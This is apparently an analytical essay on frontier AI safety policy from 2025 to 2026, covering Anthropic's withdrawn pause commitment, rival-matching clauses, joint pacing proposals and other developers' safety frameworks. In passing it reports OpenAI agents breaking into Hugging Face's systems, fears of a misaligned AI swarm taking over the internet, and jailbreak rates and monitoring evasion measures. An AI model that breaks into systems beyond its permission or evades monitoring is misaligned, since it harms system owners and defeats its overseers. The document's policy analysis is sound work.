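Besides citing ambiguous tests and slow governments, Anthropic argued publicly that no single company could put some of the stronger safeguards in place. It cited the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which had judged that security good enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic had left its higher safety levels mostly blank and could have defined them to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the intent of the policy.

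Anthropic also described a collective action problem in which, if one developer pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

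Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, says the main reason was flaws in the original design rather than the lack of regulation, which he regards as nothing new. The Level 3 goal of resisting jailbreaks had worked fairly well because it was ambitious but achievable, while the Level 3 security goal had produced mixed results. For Level 4, Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the model weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could try long shots or improve security gradually and hope the deadline never came.

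He also thinks the pause commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have been extremely damaging to the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself.

This is his best argument, because a rule works badly when the people who measure the danger have the most to lose from finding it. But the same facts also support having someone else measure it, and Anthropic did not bring in embedded evaluators until eight months after it dropped the commitment.

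Karnofsky also considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed its escape clause. He rejected this because he doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. He feared that rivals would instead learn that companies can scrap commitments as soon as they become inconvenient.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Amodei used the prisoner's dilemma to explain the events of 2022. Karnofsky thinks it no longer applies, because some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

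That alone does not rule out the dilemma, because a player in such a dilemma also gains when the other side stops. The difference must be in how a company ranks a joint pause. The table shows the two cases, with 4 as the outcome the company likes best.

| Outcome | A company in a prisoner's dilemma | The challenger Karnofsky's argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the leader pauses | 4 | 4 |
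| Both pause | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 3 |
| It pauses while the leader races | 1 | 1 |

Two companies in the middle column would both gain from a pause that each could verify, so it is useful for one to promise to stop if the other does. The challenger in the right-hand column would reject this offer because a joint pause would keep it in second place.

Some companies probably do think like this, although Karnofsky declines to name them, but others may not. If Anthropic and OpenAI are both in the middle column, a conditional promise could still work between them, provided the challengers are far enough behind that both could tolerate a short pause. Karnofsky accepts that a few developers well ahead of the rest could slow down somewhat, and that the situation could change, but he argues that Anthropic could not be sure enough of that to bind itself in advance.

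### Who loosened first

In October 2024, Anthropic became the first of the four largest framework publishers to add a broad exception for competition from ordinary rivals. Google DeepMind followed in February 2025, when it revised its framework to describe certain safeguards as industry-wide recommendations and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

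Meta published its first framework that same month. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" made the threshold depend partly on competitors, because a capability they already offered might not count.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

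All four companies had a provision of this kind within about six months, faster than they had first adopted frameworks. The order of adoption fits imitation of Anthropic, but there is good evidence for a common cause here too. ARC Evals had recommended such a provision to everyone in 2023, and each company had the same commercial reason to want one.

Google DeepMind made the larger retreat first, turning some of its safeguards into industry-wide recommendations a year before Anthropic did the same in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic may have borrowed the idea or reached it independently, but either way it moved towards a rival's weaker position.

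*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a comparison of twelve frameworks, found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time. It also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic does publish a log of its changes with reasons, which makes its retreats unusually easy to trace.

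Williams and Freund worried that others would treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Karnofsky hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, including the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Neither seems to have happened on any scale by December 2026. No major rival has matched the Risk Reports, and none appears to have cited version 3.0 as a reason to loosen its framework. The second finding is only mildly reassuring, because the main rivals had already made their promises conditional and had less to withdraw.

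### Why matching promises can settle at any level

Suppose three companies each have a safety standard, scored out of ten, and each promises only to be as careful as the less careful of the other two. Writing s for a company's standard, the rule for company i is:

$$s_i = \min_{j \neq i} s_j$$

Each company is keeping its promise whether all three are at 8 or all three are at 3. Nothing in the rule favours 8 over 3, so the companies can end up at 3 even if all of them would prefer 8.

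One company can bring down the safety standards of a group of three, but raising them takes at least two companies moving together. If all three start at 8 and one cuts its standard to 3, the other two may follow, because each now has a rival at 3. If they all start at 3 instead, one company rising to 8 doesn't force the others to move, because each still has a rival at 3.

An unconditional minimum limits the damage. If company i will not go below a floor f, whatever its rivals do, the rule becomes:

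$$s_i = \max\left(f_i,\ \min_{j \neq i} s_j\right)$$

Suppose three companies each promise to match the lowest standard among their rivals, but never to go below a fixed floor. The floors are 5, 4 and 2. If the company with the lowest floor cuts its standard from 8 to 2, the others fall only to 5 and 4, and the first company must then return to 4 to keep its own promise. Even modest unconditional promises therefore limit how far standards can fall, which is a good reason to care about the short list of things Anthropic says it will do regardless of its competitors. Williams and Freund thought that list could have been longer, and suggested adding a minimum budget or staff for Anthropic's safety goals and board approval before the release of models above a certain capability level.

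A company could also promise to match its best rival instead of its weakest, so that one company's improvement would lead the others to improve, as in a race to the top. Anthropic's third commitment works this way, and Williams and Freund encouraged other companies to copy it. But it covers only safeguards that cost Anthropic about as much as they cost the rival, and it does not require delay. It should help inexpensive measures spread, such as the newer bioweapon filters. It does little for a safeguard that takes two years to build, which is the kind that would need a pause.

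In its clause, OpenAI promises to keep its safety standards above those of a careless rival. It therefore cannot set a new low itself, but the rival's standards still determine how far OpenAI may lower its own.

Promises to match rivals' safety standards depend on companies being able to see those standards. Companies can read each other's published frameworks, but they can't inspect a competitor's security or internal tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments apply. Because it requires "strong evidence" before it raises its standard to match rivals, it doesn't have to do so if other companies keep theirs secret. Credible outside auditors at every developer would make matching promises much more useful.

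### The dispute over the broken promise

Many people in the AI safety community had treated the pause as binding, and some wrote that others had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky says people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for that impression. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always included exceptions. Williams and Freund agree about the exceptions but say Anthropic failed to correct the impression.

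In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned. He also notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made these commitments. Karnofsky always thought of the first RSP as a draft that would change, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design if he had expected people to treat it as sacred. That explains his own position well enough, but it does not excuse colleagues who, according to their critics, had told outsiders to hold the company to the policy.

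A company that can rewrite its commitment when it would apply has not really committed itself, and Karnofsky more or less accepts this. He does not believe that such a policy would make any frontier developer slow down significantly on its own, so he sees little harm in saying so. By METR's count, eight companies had set conditions for halting development by the end of 2025. If he is right, those conditions were worth little from the start.

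Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, at first reacted rather negatively when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, but then became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They had already considered a real pause unlikely, and they preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

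They still listed real drawbacks to withdrawing the promise. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it might have prompted governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would not get the same reaction. They also argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation than it was. The bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress that autumn would have let the government block a model only in extreme cases, which suggests that the criticism was still fair eight months later.

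### The threshold arrives

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met a research threshold derived from the most demanding one in its old policy. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed theft at that point, and he thought Anthropic could not achieve this in time without something like a pause. If version 2.2 had still applied, the company might have had to stop development or invoke its escape clause within nine months of dropping the promise.

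The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic has reworded the threshold since February and based its decision on the models it expects to build. It does not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, meets the threshold, though it calls that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

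The current policy calls for security measures rather than a halt in development when the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to log all critical development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and fund ambitious security research. The company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

The announcement gives some support to Karnofsky's point about honesty, because Anthropic would have found it much harder to declare the threshold met if doing so had triggered a pause. But withdrawing the promise did not remove the pressure. In August, under the new policy, Anthropic still gave the public a more reassuring account of its acceleration than the one METR read in the private report.

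On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy did not clearly require this, so the company can evidently hold back without a binding promise. But a company that pauses general release can still train new models and use them in its own research, which is the activity the threshold concerns. In his essay that month, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

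## Proposals in late 2026 to limit the pace together

Amodei rejects a pause, but since September 2026 he has argued that frontier developers should slow down together. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because rivals would carry on, and a shared limit would remove that objection. OpenAI also made proposals that autumn, so the exchange is a fairly direct test of whether a step by one company leads its closest rival to do the same.

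### From September to December

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

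Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. He argued that an extra year or two spent on making models behave as intended could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei wanted every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

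Others had proposed this before him. Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* refers to a letter from that summer in which more than 1,300 employees, from every American frontier developer, called for pacing.

OpenAI also called for common standards that autumn, in September for reporting incidents and in November for measuring capability. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's internal record of how well its models predict text, and suggested that developers base common limits on it. On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which proposed a training delay and a waiting period for new models. Within hours, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. On 4 December Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf.

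The same-day timing on 30 November is weak evidence of influence, because Pachocki had published the core of OpenAI's idea eight days earlier. Pachocki's text, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is better evidence. Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the urgency of "shared safety measures" outweighed this. The word "shared" links to Amodei's September essay. OpenAI had not credited Anthropic when it explained the origins of its Frontier Governance Framework, so the link is some evidence of Anthropic's influence. However, Altman tied the proposal to the White House Accord, and the employees' letter and the summer's break-ins had put pressure on both companies.

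### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning follows, in which developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving well.

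InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I Really Hope Google Crushes Them", 2026) gives the fullest account of how Anthropic is using the time. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others. It is cleaning up its training data and the artificial tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. It now trains its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, to make their weights harder to steal, and reviews the safety of any important new algorithm before using it in training. Besides restraining public releases that month, it limited internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further.

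Outsiders cannot easily tell how long the delay is, because Anthropic never published the original schedule. The company can also keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning during the delay. But moving senior researchers off capabilities work is a sacrifice, and it is hard to fake in front of METR's staff.

The waiting period is meant to prevent the fastest loop of self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its training ends. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The company can still use the model for safety work, such as cyber defence or alignment research. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

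Anthropic has released a new leading model about every two months since 2025. If models also finish training at that rate, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for almost a quarter of its time as the newest model, though researchers could still use its predecessor. A 90-day wait would keep each model out until after its successor was ready, so the AI helping with that research would always be at least one generation behind.

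Anthropic calls the 14-day period a trial, says it may lengthen it, and promises to publish any changes. The period's effect will depend largely on how Anthropic treats partly trained versions, which a company could use before the 14 days begin.

Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives any rival that expected investors to punish a delay a small reason to reconsider.

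### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's proposal depends on a quantity called perplexity. A language model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average surprise at the token that actually comes next. If p is the probability the model had given to that token, then over N tokens:

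$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as L. InfoQ gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with later models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4, and would be 47% for a model at 0.76. That last gain looks small, but Pachocki says that models at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another, and he expects a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining research as early as 2027.

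Under his proposal, developers would each commit not to train past an agreed score until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a milestone, such as a monitoring method better than reading a model's written reasoning. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman turned this into two principles. The first is that the gap between superintelligence and people should have a ceiling, which can rise as safety improves. The second is that developers should have to prove their safeguards are good enough before crossing each capability threshold. They think the ceiling is necessary even if alignment succeeds perfectly, because people might be unable to control a system they cannot understand. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people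 AI can get*.

Amodei's legislative proposals also include capability thresholds tied to safety standards, so the two companies' stated positions are close, though they disagree about what to measure.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, thanked Pachocki and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger model.

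OpenAI's own figures support him. Mowshowitz points out that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, they show little improvement in pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap set near GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have blocked very little of what OpenAI sold before 2026. The measure looks more useful now, because the figures improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

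Kaplan also argues that a developer could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point with the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary English badly. Even honest companies would struggle to compare scores, because loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If two equally good models read the same passage with a total surprise of 100, and one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses are 1.0 and 0.8.

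He still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of artificial tasks for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers a way to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Ivanov compared public models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity, and their capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best public models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be enough to roughly cancel the doubling METR found at Anthropic.

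Kaplan proposes tracking three other things alongside loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are better targets, but companies would need to agree on how to measure them, and Anthropic and METR had disagreed about the last one a month earlier. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other pacing proposals, and could be one part of a better scheme, which seems the most sensible use for it.

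### Which steps drew a match

The table separates what each company did from what it only proposed.

| Step | Who and when | Status | Other company's response by 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, from October | Taken | OpenAI announced its own on 16 November |
| Publishing pretraining loss | OpenAI, 22 November | Taken | Anthropic published its figures on 4 December |
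| Common limits based partly on loss | OpenAI, 22 and 30 November | Proposed | Anthropic wants more measures and offers to collaborate |
| Delaying the next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Anthropic, 30 November | Taken | No matching delay announced |
| 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic, 30 November | Taken, as a trial | No matching wait announced |
| 60- to 90-day wait in law | Anthropic, 30 November | Proposed | No clear response |

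Under pressure, Anthropic matched OpenAI's disclosure in twelve days. Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, and Ajeya Cotra of METR had hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI. This is roughly how Amodei says a race to the top works, except that OpenAI set the example and Anthropic followed.

Both of the matched steps were small sacrifices compared with delaying a training run. InfoQ reported on 18 November that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety requirements, but that was before Anthropic announced its delay. Five days is too short to conclude that OpenAI will not follow, since it took a month to match Anthropic on evaluators.

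Google, Meta, SpaceX's xAI and the Chinese developers do not seem to have publicly delayed a training run, adopted a waiting period or published comparable loss figures. The three American companies had signed the White House Accord, and some of their staff had signed the pacing letter, but neither committed the companies to a slower pace. Amodei cites this kind of gap as the reason for legislation, since one company that drops its safeguards can endanger everyone even if the rest are careful.

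Some critics think an American slowdown would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement was serious. Amodei expects much more from an extra year or two. They disagree largely about how hard alignment is, and neither can demonstrate the answer.

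### Zarkesh's letter

Four days before Amodei's second essay, Shaya Zarkesh doubted in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that Anthropic could cooperate with OpenAI at all. Zarkesh had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months earlier. Zarkesh credits the company for its evaluators, its training delay and its transfer of researchers to safety, but doubts that it has made the world better off.

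Zarkesh argues that people who believe Anthropic is likelier than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify weakening a safety rule to keep up. The belief also gives the company a motive to distrust its rivals, because Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying that others cannot be trusted to lead. If OpenAI's safety steps were sincere, Anthropic would have less reason to race, so its staff have a motive to see those steps as tactics. They also have a personal motive, since the alternative is to admit that their own work may have done harm.

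Zarkesh applies this to the perplexity figures, which developers normally guard closely, and calls their publication a "true olive branch". The letter also acknowledges that OpenAI may expect a perplexity limit to help its own competitive position. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic will find reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and may be unable to separate those arguments from its commercial interests.

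Anthropic does not seem to have answered the letter directly, but Kaplan's post eight days later is a partial test. He raised reasonable arguments against the mechanism. Independent analysts had made most of them too, and Pachocki himself had listed the neglect of later training as a problem, so Kaplan need not have had an ulterior motive for raising them. He also treated OpenAI's disclosure as a genuine contribution and made a similar one in return, which a company would not do if it thought the gesture was a trick. The harder test will be whether Anthropic accepts an imperfect limit that reduces its lead. That lead may be small. CA23 argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month to spare when it most needs to slow down, which is shorter than the delay it has just announced.

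### Suspicion of both companies

Much of the public reaction was hostile. InfoQ quotes users who suspected Anthropic of wanting a federal charter like a bank's, and OpenAI of wanting a freeze before it ran out of money. Others expected internal research to continue regardless of what the companies announced.

The details of the proposals do not fit a plan to keep small companies out. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mostly slows whoever is in front, and a cap on pretraining gives companies below the cap time to catch up. A plan to hold back Google is more plausible. Pretraining favors the company with the most computing power, and Google can outspend both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a cap could remove part of its advantage. This could affect which limit Anthropic and OpenAI prefer even if both are sincere.

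Amodei says the regulation he supports falls wholly or disproportionately on frontier companies. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, replied that the model bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what he says today's leading models use. The laws in California and New York start at 10^26. Sacks argued that because the bill also counts computing used in later training, a start-up that adapts an open model could face audits, embedded evaluators and the risk of a court-ordered halt.

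If Sacks has described the definition correctly, it is much too broad for a law about frontier AI and undercuts Amodei's assurance. The burden on start-ups would also depend on whether the bill has another test, such as California's $500 million revenue threshold, but Sacks mentions none.

Amodei has moved away from that draft's proposal to override several state safety laws, a point that mattered more to safety advocates. In his second essay, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability.

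## Whether safety norms reached xAI, Meta, Mistral and Chinese developers

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI responded to each other's proposals while most other developers stayed silent. Safety norms matter most for the companies least inclined to adopt them. xAI, Meta, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, a Chinese developer) signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so they had at least promised to publish safety frameworks. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three other leading Chinese developers, had made no such promise.

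There seems to be no public case of a danger threshold changing a release at any of these seven companies. They differ a good deal in what they have published.

### xAI

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, just before the French summit. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI promised a finished version within three months. xAI (2025) published that version on 20 August, about three months late.

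In the meantime, xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. The company said it had tested the model internally (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). OpenAI and Anthropic employees publicly criticized xAI within days. It published a model card for Grok 4 six weeks after the launch, on the same day as the final framework.

The company has published a card for most major releases since, though not always on time. Its cards for Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and Grok 4.20 in April 2026 both covered dangerous capabilities. xAI, which has traded as SpaceXAI since SpaceX bought it, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) criticized the company for releasing it without safety documentation. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. California's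 SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, so xAI may have broken the law unless it had posted the required information elsewhere.

The next card, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), was much better. It runs to about 40 pages and includes tests of the model with its safeguards removed, which is the right way to find out what it could do for someone who got past them. xAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version to check its findings on hacking. The card reports some unflattering results, including that Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in 3.9% of one set of jailbreak attempts, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5.

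The card is weakest at connecting the test results to a decision. xAI writes that Grok 4.6 scores below its framework's safety thresholds for dual-use biological knowledge, but nobody outside the company can check this because the public framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, contains no numerical thresholds. The model scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology skills. In the test designers' 2025 results, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. Grok's score doesn't prove that it could help someone build a weapon, but it makes xAI's conclusion of "limited actionable uplift" hard to accept without seeing the threshold.

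xAI used to have numbers. In the December 2025 version of the framework, xAI (2025) still had its one-in-twenty limit on answering restricted questions and its limit on lying. Both limits had disappeared by June. They were poor limits, but an outsider could at least have caught xAI breaking them.

In their place, xAI (2026) promises to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable". This is stronger on paper because it covers development as well as release, but xAI decides what is acceptable and gives no measurable test for it. xAI also commits to a full risk assessment only once a year, with smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. It released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in less than three months, and Grok 4.7 had a new and larger base model.

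The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had already given xAI a failing grade. Its reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure tied a breach to a decision about release, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Their evidence stops on 3 June, before the new framework and the longer cards, so the grade may now be somewhat harsh, but the problem with the thresholds remains.

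In the introduction to the Grok 4.6 card, xAI writes that it will "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". This looks like a reference to Anthropic, whose Fable 5 hands many biology questions to an older model. Throughout the card, xAI also labels Fable 5's scores "with fallback". Amodei had said, without naming any companies, that rivals were using Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it, and xAI does roughly that here in a safety document.

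The other passage concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat as a danger to watch. xAI presents it as a selling point. An early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make its own chat service run faster, tested 297 changes, and produced three that xAI now uses. The framework does not list automated research among its four main risks, which are weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI took that list from the European Union's Code of Practice, a legal minimum that also leaves out automated research.

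Grok 4.7 is the best evidence that some safety practices reach xAI. In September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) advertised an "entirely new safeguard stack" and high scores for refusing dangerous requests. It also said that only invited cybersecurity partners could use the model's offensive hacking abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted similar arrangements between April and June. xAI now markets safety as a feature, as Amodei hoped rivals would, although it emphasises that its safeguards rarely get in the way.

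### The Grok image scandal

xAI's worst public embarrassment concerned sexual images made with Grok, which had little to do with catastrophic risk. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into images made without the consent of the people shown. Days later he ordered the company to stop, in a letter that also covered sexual images of children (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)). A month later he was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped and said xAI had deflected responsibility, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

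Before its stock market listing, SpaceX warned investors that Grok's looser modes could bring lawsuits, reputational damage and limits on distribution, as PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* reported. Securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning is weak evidence that the company's attitude to safety changed. Grok 4.6 gave no forbidden help in xAI's child-safety tests, but it produces only text, so the result does not cover the image tools that caused the scandal.

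The episode falls outside most safety frameworks, which cover catastrophic risks, but it shows how xAI responds to pressure from a regulator. xAI wrote its December framework to comply with SB 53, yet around the same time it sued California over a separate law on disclosing training data. According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, it sued Colorado in April over that state's AI Act. xAI seems to accept requirements to publish a safety policy, which burden it little, and to fight laws it finds more intrusive.

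A former xAI engineer alleges that the company fired him after he raised concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). Nobody has established this, but such an allegation makes staff less likely to press for better practice from within.

### Meta

Meta published its framework in early February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic published its own and about a week before the French summit. The framework was fairly serious. Meta described particular catastrophes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and asked how much a model would help someone cause them. It promised to keep a model inside the company if the model gave significant help, and to stop development at a higher threshold. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models at the time, so the promise not to release applied to its main way of distributing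 AI.

Months later Meta refused to sign the European Code of Practice. It remained the most notable company outside the Code in January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Act still applies to Meta, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information, inspect models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)).

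Meta improved in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited it with more detailed threat modelling, more internal and external testing, and rewards for people who find flaws related to catastrophic risk. They also noted that it had begun to address loss of control. They were less impressed by the framework's authority, since Meta does not disclose its thresholds and its board has no stated power over releases. One reviewer thought it dealt inadequately with chemical and biological risks. Meta also weakened its promise to pause.

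So Meta moved towards the leaders on testing and documentation, and loosened its promises when they did. The most likely cause is pressure from American and European deadlines. According to the reviewers' summary, five developers, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as those deadlines approached. Hiring may also have contributed. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a number of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and people who have worked under a framework may expect one at their next employer. That would be influence of the kind Amodei describes, but nobody has shown that the new recruits helped shape Meta's framework.

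### Mistral

Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish a safety framework by the deadline, the Paris summit. The Future of Life Institute still found no framework in June 2026 and wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk.

Mistral's models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. In its defence, the company told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the Institute's approach penalises open models, and that businesses using Mistral's models can build in whatever safety controls their situation requires. It also argued that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are the check on it.

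This is partly right. A hospital may need different controls from a software company, and outside researchers can examine an open model much more closely than a closed one. Much university interpretability research depends on that access. A company whose customers run its model themselves will also tend to score lower on an index that gives credit for filters on a company's own service.

But a customer who wants to build a weapon will not add the controls. A safety framework covers the earlier decision of whether to release the model at all, which matters more for open models because nobody can recall the weights. When Meta's main models were open, it had written down conditions under which it would not release one. Open weights don't prevent Mistral from doing the same.

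Mistral could have given Axios a better argument, which is that an open model adds little risk if a stronger one is already available. American government testers judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026 (CAISI, 2026), which implies that Mistral's models were less capable. But a company can honestly make this argument only if it has tested its own model, and the Institute found little of substance in Mistral's risk assessments.

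Mistral signed the Code of Practice, which may lead it to adopt a safety framework where the Seoul commitments did not. Signatories show their frameworks to European regulators but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risk. Mistral may therefore have a framework that the public has not seen.

### Chinese companies

Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original signatories at Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. None of the three had published a framework by the end of 2025, by METR's count, and Z.ai still had none in June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either.

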